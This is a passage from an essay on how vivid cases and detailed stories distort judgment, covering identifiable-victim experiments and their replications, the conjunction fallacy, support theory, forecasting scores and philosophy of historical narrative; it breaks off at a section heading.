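In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) asked whether people would treat victims more consistently if they thought harder about their choices. In the first of four experiments, 121 people each earned $5 and could give some of it to Save the Children. Half read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and saw her picture. The rest read figures about hunger in Africa, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Before the appeal, some read a short lesson explaining that specific people evoke stronger reactions than statistics do.

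| Appeal | Average gift without the lesson | Average gift after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Figures about hunger | $1.17 | $1.26 |
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |

The lesson nearly removed the gap, but only because people gave less to Rokia. A second experiment found no sign that it mattered whether the lesson said people react "more" to individuals or "less" to statistics.

In the third experiment, people gave $2.38 after reading about Rokia, $1.14 after reading the figures and $1.43 after reading both. Adding the figures to Rokia's story reduced donations, although her need was the same. In the fourth, some people did arithmetic beforehand, while others wrote down their feelings about words such as "baby". Those who did arithmetic gave less to Rokia than those who described their feelings. Neither task changed what people gave in response to the figures.

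Small and colleagues conclude that deliberation weakens sympathy for an identified victim without creating any for victims described by statistics. Their first experiment gives only mixed support for an explanation based on feelings. People who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the figures. Their feelings correlated more strongly with their donations (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups), but with about thirty people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

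The two appeals also differ in the same three ways as Schelling's examples, and in what a donation would achieve. Rokia's donors are told that their gift will change her life, while $5 can do very little about three million hungry children. Someone might reasonably prefer a gift with a visible result, whether or not the appeal names the recipient.

### The replications

In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from earlier experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. With an effect that small, someone who read about an identified victim would be more generous than someone who read about an unidentified one roughly 53% of the time. The effect seemed reliable mainly under conditions close to those of Rokia's case, such as an appeal for money with a photograph of one poor child who was not to blame for being poor.

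Even 0.05 may be too high. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) point out that the three studies in the meta-analysis with the most statistical power found almost no effect. One of them had 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. Maximilian Maier and his colleagues reanalysed the data to allow for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, and their estimate was 0.002.

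In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) also tried to replicate the work with Rokia. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as failed. It gives a partial eta squared of .000, so identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in what people said they would give. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is only .003, or 0.3% of the variation.

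Majumder and colleagues repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans and analyzed data from 1,835 of them. The original had just over a hundred students. On average, people were willing to give about $3 of an imagined $5, whether they read about one child or eight, and whether or not they saw names and pictures. Seeing a name and picture made no significant difference to giving even for a single child, and it did not make people more distressed.

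Both replications used online samples and hypothetical donations. People may be equally generous to everyone when they don't have to pay. This is a serious objection to Maier and colleagues' result, because Small and colleagues had used real cash. It is a weaker objection to Majumder and colleagues' result, because the experiment they repeated also used hypothetical donations.

Their $5 limit is a bigger problem. More than a third of those who read about identified American children chose the maximum, and some might have offered more for one child than for eight without the limit. The original let people name any amount. The researchers also had to use slightly distorted copies of the original photographs. Still, the experiment could detect fairly small differences. Participants offered about a quarter of a standard deviation less when the children had Russian names than when the children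 had American ones.

This evidence suggests that identifying a victim makes little difference to most people's generosity. A photograph of a single child may still raise more real money than statistics do, and neither replication retested Small and Loewenstein's idea of a victim who has already been chosen but whose identity is unknown. Testing both would take large experiments with real donations.

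### How often it happens

Rokia's case doesn't show how many children in Mali go hungry, whether or not people give more to her. A true case proves that something can happen and may show how. But readers can't tell how common such cases are without knowing how many cases the writer had to choose from, as with the journalist who searched 500 barriers for a failure.

Suppose a flood barrier fails in another city, and a newspaper reports that Ellen, aged 71, drowned in her basement flat. The city had sent its flood warning by text message, and she had no mobile phone. If the report is accurate, it disproves B's belief that modern warnings reach everyone.

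A now wants to know how dangerous it is to live in a basement there. If 50 people lived in the flooded basements and only Ellen drowned, the death rate was 2%. If 20,000 people lived in them, it was 0.005%. The newspaper's report about Ellen could be the same in both cases.

Even a complete count would leave a lot of uncertainty. With one death among 1,000 people, the best estimate of the risk is 1 in 1,000, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. If the risk really was 1 in 1,000 and people's fates were independent, there was a 37% chance that nobody would die and there would be no story to tell.

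If the newspaper chose Ellen from a longer list, her story may also give the wrong idea of how people usually die in floods, because an elderly woman alone in her flat makes a more moving story than a man who drove into an underpass. Suppose 30 people drowned, 25 of them in cars and two in basements. Free mobile phones for basement tenants could then have saved at most two, while closing the underpasses might have saved many more.

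A story like Ellen's draws attention away from the people who were at risk but survived. Jenni and Loewenstein give the example of air travel, where 120 expected deaths in a year are a tiny fraction of the millions who fly. Once a plane has crashed and killed all 120 people on board, the deaths are 120 out of 120. Ellen's story likewise presents one death out of one person at risk, which may make drowning seem common as well as terrible, though Jenni and Loewenstein asked people how important it was to prevent deaths, not how common they thought such deaths were.

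One case can show a lot about how common something is when we already know that all the cases are alike. A chemist who has carefully measured the melting point of one pure sample of copper doesn't need to melt a thousand more. People and floods vary much more than copper does, but some of the things that affect them are uniform. If the city sent every warning by text message, it could not directly warn anyone without a mobile phone. Officials can count the residents without one, perhaps 3,000 out of 60,000. Ellen's story suggested what to count, and the count doesn't depend on whether she was typical.

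A may still call her death typical of how cities treat poor tenants, while B calls it a tragic exception. Both claims are about people who are not in the story. A and B could look up how the other victims died, and B could accept what they find without first accepting A's view of officials.

### Sympathy and proportion

Scholars also disagree about whether it is reasonable to care more about identified victims. Jenni and Loewenstein quote Douglas MacLean's complaint that efforts to rescue such victims "defy economic or even risk-minimizing sense". Allan Gibbard thinks it is immoral not to act when we can save an identifiable life. Jenni and Loewenstein think the answer depends on what causes the preference. If people favour a victim only because they have seen more of her, a policy based on their preference would let the news media decide who gets help.

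Small and colleagues see inconsistency as the bias, since there is no agreed amount that anyone ought to give. They admit that teaching people to be consistent had a bad result in their experiments, writing that "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness." They suggest that sympathy for one person may be a second-best arrangement, in which some money goes to the wrong place but people give more overall. The replications weaken this defence. If identifying a victim hardly increases giving, there is little extra money to make up for what is misspent.

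Others blame statistics for making deaths seem less real than they are. According to a 2005 commentary in the Taipei Times, anyone who has sat at a deathbed may have sat with a "statistical life". We say that John died of cancer, not that he died because politicians stopped paying for screening. He was part of a statistic before that decision and a particular man with a family after it. A reader who sees "30 drowned" may understand the number and still have little idea of what happened to each person. Ellen's story could help with that if stories can convey what an experience is like.

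Both views can be right, because people can misjudge how bad a death is as well as how many deaths there are. Suppose that missed flood warnings kill one person a year in A's city and faulty heaters kill 30. Ellen's story may persuade A that a lonely, preventable death is twice as bad as A had thought. That gives A a reason to care twice as much about both dangers, but the heaters still deserve about 30 times as much concern as the warnings. If A's concern doubles only for the warnings, A has not applied what A learned to the people killed by heaters, whose deaths may have been just as lonely.

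The experiments give some reason to doubt that readers will apply it by themselves. Small and colleagues' participants who saw the figures gave no more after writing about their feelings than after doing arithmetic. In Majumder and colleagues' experiment, people offered about the same for eight dying children as for one. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* makes the related point that knowing about people we can't help shouldn't discourage us from helping those we can. A newspaper could make the comparison easier by printing the number of deaths from each cause beside Ellen's photograph, though in Small and colleagues' third experiment, adding figures to Rokia's story reduced donations.

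## Whether detail makes an outcome seem likelier than it is

Ellen had already drowned when the newspaper described her flat and her lack of a phone, so those details didn't make her death less certain. Details about a future flood are different, because the author could be wrong about each of them. The more an author specifies, the less likely the story is to come true exactly as written, though it often seems more likely to readers.

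### The conjunction rule

A conjunction is a claim that two or more things are all true. The conjunction rule is that it can't be more probable than any one of them:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Whenever A and B both happen, B happens, and B may also happen without A. The probability of a chain of events is the probability of the first event multiplied by the probability of each later event, given the events before it.

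Suppose the flood story has five steps. A storm cuts the power, the backup generator doesn't start, the gates stay open, the crew can't close them by hand, and the sea reaches the streets. If each step is 80% likely given those before it, the chance of all five is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If a story has five steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 given the steps before it, the probability that the whole story is true is about 0.33. With ten such steps it is about 0.11. A reader who considers the five steps one at a time will find each of them likely, and may not notice that the whole story is about twice as likely to be wrong as right.

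The 33% is the probability of the story as told. The barrier could also fail in ways the author left out, so a reader who accepts these figures should put the chance of a flood at 33% or higher.

### A diplomatic crisis with and without a cause

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether forecasters follow the rule. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both this suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman also asked about oil, and they asked some of 245 Canadian students about a flood. The table gives geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

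| Outcome | Estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in US–Soviet relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

In each row, people judged the outcome with a cause to be more likely than the outcome alone, which it cannot be. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people finding it more natural to judge how probable the effect would be if the cause occurred than how probable it is that both occur. An invasion of Poland could easily have led to a break in relations, and thinking about this raises people's estimate of the probability that both would happen.

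One study used a question about a health survey to test how much the link between two events matters. Of the students asked, 58% thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, only 29% made the same kind of mistake. Stories are full of such links because writers usually give their characters reasons for what they do.

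Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely than it is. Students read about a smuggler under police investigation and ranked several possible findings. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the possibility was that he had killed an employee to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did, although this version excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a lawyer who guesses at a missing motive may make a case more convincing while making it less likely to be true.

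Perhaps people understood "probable" to mean something like "informative". If a friend asks what the smuggler has been up to, the answer with a motive is more useful. Tversky and Kahneman accept that this could contribute to the errors, but they also found errors when people placed bets. Students chose a sequence of colours to bet on in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses. Yet when another 88 students saw the arguments for each choice, 76% picked the correct argument, which suggests that most people accept the rule once they see that it applies.

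### Spelling out the possibilities

A list of possible causes can also raise people's estimates. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. In their theory, a description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and

judged probability = support for the description ÷ (its support + support for the alternative)

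If "the barrier fails" has a support of 1 and "the barrier holds" has a support of 9, someone will put the chance of failure at 1 in 10. The description "the barrier fails because of a surge, neglect, a software fault or anything else" covers the same events but brings more evidence to mind. If its support is 2, the judged probability rises to 2 in 11, or about 18%. Listing the ways the barrier could hold would push the estimate back down.

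Tversky and Koehler call such a list "unpacking". In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested its effect on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read about a 22-year-old actress with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second group gave the three added conditions and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

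In a second experiment, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of only one of four outcomes. On average, they gave a 14% chance that he would die in hospital, 26% that he would leave but die within a year, 55% that he would live between one and ten years, and 69% that he would live more than ten years. Only one of these outcomes can happen, but the averages add up to 164%. According to Redelmeier and colleagues, all four averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

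In a group of 149 medical students, some estimated the chance that the same patient would survive his stay in hospital, and the rest estimated the chance that he would die there. Their average estimates were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%, so the doctors were not simply overestimating whatever they were asked about. Surviving and dying are the only two possibilities, so mentioning one brings the other to mind. A doctor judging whether the man will live more than ten years can more easily overlook the three other outcomes.

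Experts in other fields show the same effect. *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) reports that experienced auditors more than doubled their probability estimate for a hypothesis when the researchers split it into four that together meant the same thing. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) calls the effect robust, and found that unpacking raised people's estimates of carbon emissions from travel. Leblanc's master's thesis (1996) found an exception. Suggesting other diagnoses to novice diagnosticians did not weaken their belief in the one they already had in mind, although support theory predicts it should.

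### Imagining and explaining

People may also become more confident of an outcome just by imagining it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted.

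Carroll proposed that an event seems more probable when it is easier to imagine. Students who also explained the outcome were no more affected than those who only imagined it, although earlier researchers had thought that people needed to explain an event, and so connect it with possible causes, before it would seem more likely. In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended the finding to people's own lives. People who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, came to think it more likely to happen to them. Imagining also influenced what people later agreed to do.

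Koehler reviewed experiments of both kinds in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and offered a different account. He thinks people who imagine or explain an outcome temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. Someone who imagines the barrier failing may think a rusty hinge fits that outcome, without asking how often barriers that hold also have rust.

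If Koehler is right, anything that makes people treat a claim as true for a while can raise their confidence in it. Reading a story could easily do this, which may help explain why Green and Brock's more absorbed readers thought stabbings were more common. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) also say that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of an outcome that someone has merely specified, particularly when they first imagine or explain it.

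### Scenario exercises

Some consultants ask clients to imagine several futures in detail, hoping to make them less sure of themselves. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the technique on experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Econlib (2006) quotes his account, in which the consultants urge clients "to stretch their conceptions of the possible" and then write full stories about how each future could come about.

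The exercises made experts take more futures seriously. But as the experts raised their estimates for one future after another, they did not lower the rest to match, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 1. Someone who gives three such futures a probability of 0.5 each should be willing to pay 50p for a bet on each one that returns £1 if it happens. They would spend £1.50 and get back at most £1, since no more than one of the futures can happen.

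The main finding of Tetlock's book is that open-minded experts, whom he calls foxes, forecast better than hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory. The scenario exercises were an exception, because foxes found more of the stories plausible and so inflated their estimates more than hedgehogs did. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a related pattern in that experts strongly committed to a theory were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way.

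### When the higher estimate is the better one

The conjunction rule shows that the two groups of forecasters in Istanbul could not both be right, but it doesn't show which was wrong. Perhaps those who estimated the break alone hadn't thought of Poland and so gave too low a figure. The results for oil fit this explanation. Tversky and Kahneman suggest the effect was smaller there because a large fall in consumption makes people think of high prices anyway.

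The Stanford doctors may have improved their estimates in a similar way. Pain in the lower right abdomen is a textbook sign of appendicitis, so the doctors whose list included appendicitis were probably nearer the truth. Likewise, a reader whose catch-all estimate is too low should raise the chance of failure after a story mentions a cause they had missed. The Tel Aviv doctors' estimates were too high in total, and forgetting can't explain this, since nobody needs a reminder that a patient might live for another five years.

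People can also underestimate a chain of events if they treat its steps as independent. Suppose that each of five faults at the barrier has a 40% chance of occurring. If they were unrelated, the chance of all five would be about 1%. But they may all result from the same cuts to maintenance. If the first has a 40% chance and each of the others is 90% likely given the faults before it, the chance is

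0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.26

The story's probability is still below 40%, as the conjunction rule requires. But a sceptic who multiplied 0.4 by itself five times would underestimate that probability by a factor of about 25. A story can help here if it shows why one fault would cause the next.

A detailed story may also represent many others like it. If the barrier could fail in twenty mutually exclusive ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance of failure is 20%. An author can describe only one of these, perhaps the one with the power cut, but it would be unfair to dismiss the warning because that one has only a 1% chance. Tversky and Kahneman similarly warn that scenarios lead people to underestimate outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. For these outcomes, a detailed story of success may mislead people more than a detailed story of failure.

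The defence works only if the variants are real and the reader hasn't already counted them. If fifteen of the twenty paths depend on a generator that the city has since replaced with a reliable one, about 5% remains.

### Telling correction from inflation

A reader whose estimate has risen can begin by writing down probabilities for all the possible outcomes, defined so that no two can happen together. Suppose that after the flood story they give a 15% chance that the barrier fails because of software, 10% that it fails for another reason and 90% that it holds. These add up to 115%, so at least one is too high. If on reflection the reader lowers "holds" to 75%, they have decided that the story corrected an oversight. If they still think 90% is right, they have to cut the two failure estimates by a total of 15 points.

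Dividing every figure by 1.15 would also make the total 100%, but this assumes that all three are too high in the same proportion. If the reader has just finished a story about software, the software figure is probably the most inflated. Checking the total can also fail to reveal a problem if the reader considers only "fails" and "holds", because people's estimates for two outcomes tend to add up to 100% even when both are wrong.

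Thinking in numbers of cases helps. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage had had one and were over 55, 65% of them gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. The rate fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Someone reading the flood story could imagine 100 similar barriers, and ask how many would lose power in a storm and how many of those would have a generator that didn't start.

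In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a training course in scenario development that took less than an hour a year and taught forecasters, among other things, to make their probabilities add up to 100%. He considers the training a rare case where teaching people to overcome biases improved their decisions, but forecasters learned several techniques together, so the result doesn't show how much the 100% rule contributed.

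Readers can also compare the story with a rival that is just as detailed. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, rather than one specific diagnosis with an unspecified "something else". In a rival to the flood story, the power and the generator would fail, but a crew member called Ruth would close the last gate with a hand crank at four in the morning, and the barrier would hold. Suppose the flood story raised a reader's estimate of the chance of failure from 5% to 15%. If the rival story brings it back to 6%, most of the rise probably came from the detail. If the estimate falls only to 13% because the reader has learned that the real gates have no hand crank, most of the rise probably corrected an estimate that had been too low.

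This comparison isn't decisive, because the rival may make the barrier seem likelier to hold than it is, and Leblanc's novices kept their first diagnosis even after hearing alternatives. Tetlock's experts also show why readers need to recheck the total after each new story.

The best check is to compare forecasts with what happens. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies, did this on a large scale. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* describes over a million forecasts of more than 500 events. The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for what happened and 0 for what didn't. Someone who gives a 10% chance of failure to a barrier that then holds scores

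(0.1 − 0)² + (0.9 − 1)² = 0.02

A lower score is better, and the score would have been 1.62 if the barrier had failed. Suppose readers put the chance of failure for each of 100 barriers at 2% before reading stories about them and at 10% afterwards.

| What happens | Average score at 2% | Average score at 10% | The stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of the 100 fail | 0.174 | 0.164 | improved the forecasts |
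| 2 of the 100 fail | 0.039 | 0.052 | made them worse |

One barrier couldn't settle the matter, and few people want to wait twenty years to score a forecast. But readers can forecast things they will know sooner, such as how many of the region's barriers will close at the first attempt in next autumn's tests. A and B could each write down their forecasts before and after reading the story, and they could agree on the scores even if they disagreed about the officials.

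## What story form adds to a chain of events

Readers can check a forecast against what happens later, but they can't test a historical account this way because the historian already knew the outcome when writing it. Philosophers of history have therefore had to look for other ways to tell whether a story explains events or only seems to.

Philosophers often begin with an example from E. M. Forster, which Velleman (2003) discusses at length in *Narrative Explanation*. "The king died and then the queen died" lists two events in order. "The king died and then the queen died of grief" also gives the cause of the second. Philosophers call a dated list of events about one subject a chronicle. A historian who turns a chronicle into a story adds connections, a beginning and an ending, and it isn't obvious that all of these additions are knowledge.

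### Hempel's general laws

In 1942 the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that proper historical explanation works the same way as explanation in physics. As *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) summarises his view, explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and facts about the circumstances. One of his examples was a car radiator that cracked overnight. It was full of water, its cap was tight and the temperature fell below freezing. Water expands when it freezes, and iron bursts under enough pressure. Anyone who knew all this the evening before could have predicted the crack.

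Hempel wrote that general laws have "quite analogous functions in history and in the natural sciences", though he knew that historians seldom state them. When historians say that farmers left the Dust Bowl for California because of drought, they rely on some generalisation that people move to where life is better, which nobody has managed to make both precise and true. Hempel called such accounts explanation sketches, which further research should fill in. On this view, the story form contributes nothing.

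Louis Mink, a philosopher of history, replied that laws apply to events only under some descriptions. We may be able to predict that a famine will cause migration, but not how many people will leave, or when. Historians usually want to explain the particular migration. *What did Danto show?*, a recent paper on this debate, accepts that history has few suitable laws but adds that philosophers already knew this.

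Hempel probably asked for too much, since an inquiry can explain why a flood barrier failed without a law that covers every barrier. But explanations based on general laws have the advantage that other cases can prove them wrong. If someone says a radiator cracked because water expands when it freezes, we can test that on other radiators, whereas a historian's "because" may not imply anything we can check outside the story.

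### What a perfect chronicler would miss

According to Lorenz, Berger and Brauch, in *Narrativity and Historical Writing*, narrative became an explicit philosophical question about history only in 1965, with Arthur Danto's *Analytical Philosophy of History*. Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens, including what people are thinking, and writes it all down. In May 1618 the Chronicler records that Protestant nobles in Prague have thrown officials out of a window. But the Chronicler can't write "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", because nobody yet knows there will be a war or that it will last thirty years.

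Danto called this a narrative sentence, meaning one that describes an event by referring to a later event. Historians use such sentences all the time. The Chronicler could record a birth in Lincolnshire in 1642 but could not describe it as the birth of the man who would explain gravity. So even a complete chronicle would leave out much of what we want from a history. *Acts, Events, and Stories* describes Danto's answer to Hempel as a compromise, in which explanations by laws and by narrative are logically compatible but organise events in incommensurable ways.

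*What did Danto show?* uses examples from science to cast doubt on the conclusion, reached by many philosophers, that historical knowledge is unlike any other. When an animal population splits in two, biologists can't tell whether a new species has begun until many generations later. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and missed the scored rocks and moraines that a glacier had left all around them. Darwin later wrote that a burnt-down house would not have told its story more plainly than the valley did. The biologists have to wait for later events, while Darwin and Sedgwick lacked the idea that would have made sense of what had happened long before.

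The paper also argues that historians don't need a special theory of explanation for such cases. The philosopher James Woodward holds, roughly, that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Once the Thirty Years' War has happened, we can ask whether it would have happened without the events in Prague, and that question has the same form as a causal question about radiators.

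This seems right about causes, but narrative sentences also affect how a story reads. "The fatal inspection took place on 4 March" may be accurate, but it makes the inspection look fatal from the start, when to everyone in the room it was routine.

### Two million diplomatic cables

People sometimes recognise a historic event as it happens, as they did with the moon landing. In *Predicting history* (2019), Risi, Sharma and colleagues tried to find out how often people get this right, using 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats and officials sent between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of these, or 0.09%, for the official record of American foreign policy.

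To estimate what the senders thought important, the researchers scored each cable on factors like its secrecy, its urgency and whether it was meant for the president or secretary of state. As a stand-in for the Ideal Chronicler, they built a machine-learning program that could also use the text of the cables, and trained it on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978. They then compared the two methods on the 321,654 cables from 1979, of which the historians had chosen 168.

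| Method | Cables picked as historic | Picks that historians also chose | Historians' choices missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders' markings | 770 | 17 (2.2%) | 151 |
| Trained program | 200 | 27 (13.5%) | 141 |

A cable picked at random had about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being among the 168. Cables the senders had marked were about 40 times as likely to be among them, and cables the program picked were about 260 times as likely. But most picks were still wrong, and the program missed five of every six cables the historians wanted. One of the cables it ranked lowest was about a review of a policy against hiring gay people. The sender had treated it as unclassified office business, but scholars now see it as part of the history of gay rights.

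Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was "substantively correct", but their results contradict the strongest reading of his claim, that nobody can know anything about an event's significance in advance. The results may also understate how well the program did, since 83 of its 173 wrong picks were about the same subjects as its correct ones, and the historians had no reason to print every cable about a negotiation. And the experiment measures which documents one group of historians later selected, which isn't quite the same as which events mattered. Still, it shows how hard it is to pick out the few important messages among hundreds of thousands, even with far more information than any one diplomat had.

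### Knowing how it turned out

Once people know how events turned out, they easily forget how hard the outcome was to predict. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. He told some of them nothing about the result and told each of the others that a particular outcome had occurred, often falsely. He then asked how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account. People who had been told an outcome tended to give it a higher probability than those told nothing, and they also thought the facts that fitted it were more relevant. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

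Some increase can be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about the conditions that produced it. Suppose that half of all barriers are weak, with a 20% chance of failing, and half are sound, with a 2% chance. The chance that a given barrier fails is then 11%. If it does fail, it is ten times as likely to have been weak as sound, and the best estimate of how likely it was to fail rises to about 18%. But Fischhoff also asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, and they still favoured it because they couldn't put the knowledge aside.

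A history of a real flood can mislead readers through this bias even if every statement in it is true. Perhaps the maintenance crew filed 200 warnings in the ten years before the barrier failed, and three of them mentioned the hinges. A historian who knows about the hinges will quote those three. Readers then wonder how anyone could have ignored them, though the officials had 197 other warnings to deal with and no reason yet to treat the three differently.

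### Whether historians find their plots or impose them

Choosing three warnings out of 200 already gives the history a shape. In a 1978 essay that João Ohara translated as *Forma Narrativa como um Instrumento Cognitivo* (2024), Mink argues that people commonly assume such shapes exist in the past itself, as an untold story that the historian only has to uncover and pass on. He knew of no historian who would accept this if asked directly, but he thought most people rely on it anyway.

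Mink traces the assumption to an older hope that all of history would form one story. In May 1789, less than two months before the French Revolution began, the poet Friedrich Schiller told a delighted audience at Jena that universal history could explain how Europe had reached a lasting peace.

If the past did contain one untold story, true histories should fit together as parts of it. Mink pointed out that narratives don't combine this way, even when their facts do. Suppose A writes the history of a flood barrier as the decline of a public service, from a budget cut to the flood. B writes it as the story of a fine piece of engineering that protected the city for forty years and failed on one extraordinary night. The dated facts in the two books could all be consistent, and a researcher could put them in one table. But the plots don't combine into a longer one, because they begin and end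 in different places, and the flood is the natural result in A's and an exception in B's.

Mink regarded narrative as a basic way of understanding, alongside theory and metaphor, and wasn't trying to discredit it. Mechanics explains how a watch works, but no theory covers the history of a particular watch that somebody bought, lost, pawned and blamed for a missed appointment. Only a narrative can bring those events together.

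In *Metahistory* (1973), Hayden White argued that historians give events the form of a romance, tragedy, comedy or satire, and that the archives do not determine which form they choose. He read Jules Michelet's writing about France as a romance and Alexis de Tocqueville's as a tragedy.

The philosopher David Carr thinks this separates stories from life too sharply. In *Narrative and the Real World*, he argues that storytellers who look back on events extend a point of view that people already take when they act. Someone who sets out to build a barrier has an ending in mind, treats some events as obstacles and explains to others how the project is going. A historian who describes the same events as a struggle to finish the barrier hasn't imposed that plot on them.

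Carr is right about plans, and historians can check claims about people's plans against letters and minutes. But the people who cut the maintenance budget may have thought they were in a story about careful saving, and nobody planned the flood. Many of the largest changes historians describe, such as the decline of a city, were not anyone's plan. The participants also didn't know the ending, and Danto's narrative sentences require that knowledge.

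*Probing the Limits of Representation*, a 1992 volume on the Holocaust edited by the historian Saul Friedlander, raised a different objection. If historians are free to choose a plot, it seems that one could tell the murder of the European Jews as a comedy. In his chapter, White accepted that critics could appeal to the facts to reject a comic or pastoral version presented as a literal account, though he left room for ironic uses of such forms. Perry Anderson, another contributor, argued that the evidence rules out a romance or a comedy.

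The objection to a comic version is at least partly factual, because a comedy, in White's sense, ends with opposing forces reconciled, and they were not reconciled here. Plots therefore imply claims, and some of those claims are false. This is an important concession, but it doesn't show that the events contain a single untold story, because several plots may fit the same facts. If a satire about the barrier implies that nothing the officials did made any difference, B can check this by looking for a repair that worked, but it is harder to check whether forty good years matter more than one terrible night.

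### Endings that satisfy

Velleman doubts that causes are what make a series of events a story. In an example he takes from Aristotle, a man murders Mitys and later dies when a statue of Mitys falls on him. Only coincidence connects the two deaths, yet they make a good story. Noël Carroll had argued that a true narrative needs causal connections. His example of a non-narrative was the statement that Aristarchus proposed that the earth goes round the sun and Copernicus rediscovered this centuries later. Velleman explains that the murderer's death gratifies the indignation the murder aroused, while Copernicus's discovery resolves no feeling.

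Velleman compares this to hearing a clock go "tick-tock". We hear the first sound as a beginning and the second as an end, even though the two may be identical. Emotions have a similar order. Fear can start a sequence because it makes people act, and it usually gives way to something else. Grief can end one because it responds to a permanent loss. By the end of a story, the audience has settled into a stable attitude to everything that happened. They know how they feel about the events and may take this for knowing why the events occurred, which Velleman describes as mistaking "emotional closure for intellectual closure".

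Mistaking a satisfying ending for an explanation can also make a story more believable. It is usually sensible to favour the account that explains more, but readers who make this mistake will favour accounts for the wrong reason. The flood story would have an excellent ending if the official who cancelled the hinge repair were the first person to drown. But readers would learn nothing about hinges from that ending, and such a neat coincidence should make them more suspicious.

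Velleman relies on examples and on readers examining their own reactions, so he shows how the mistake could happen but not how often it does. Researchers could test for it by giving people the same account of a flood with and without the official's death, asking how well they understood why the barrier failed, and then testing what they knew. If the death raised people's ratings of their own understanding but not their test scores, that would be good evidence for Velleman's claim.

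He doesn't deny that stories usually contain causes, or that learning these causes can explain something. But a plain report of the same causes should explain just as much. In *Narrative Understanding*, Prescott-Couch (2024) largely accepts that a report can convey the same information, and defends narrative on other grounds. One of his examples is Matthew Desmond's *Evicted*, a sociological study that follows particular landlords and tenants. Its causal claims, such as that fear of eviction stops tenants from demanding repairs, would fit on a page. Prescott-Couch thinks that following the tenants trains readers' intellectual skills and attunes them to features of the social world. This is close to the idea that novels teach people what to notice, and readers would again need some other way to check whether they were noticing the right things.

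### Roth's defence of narrative explanation

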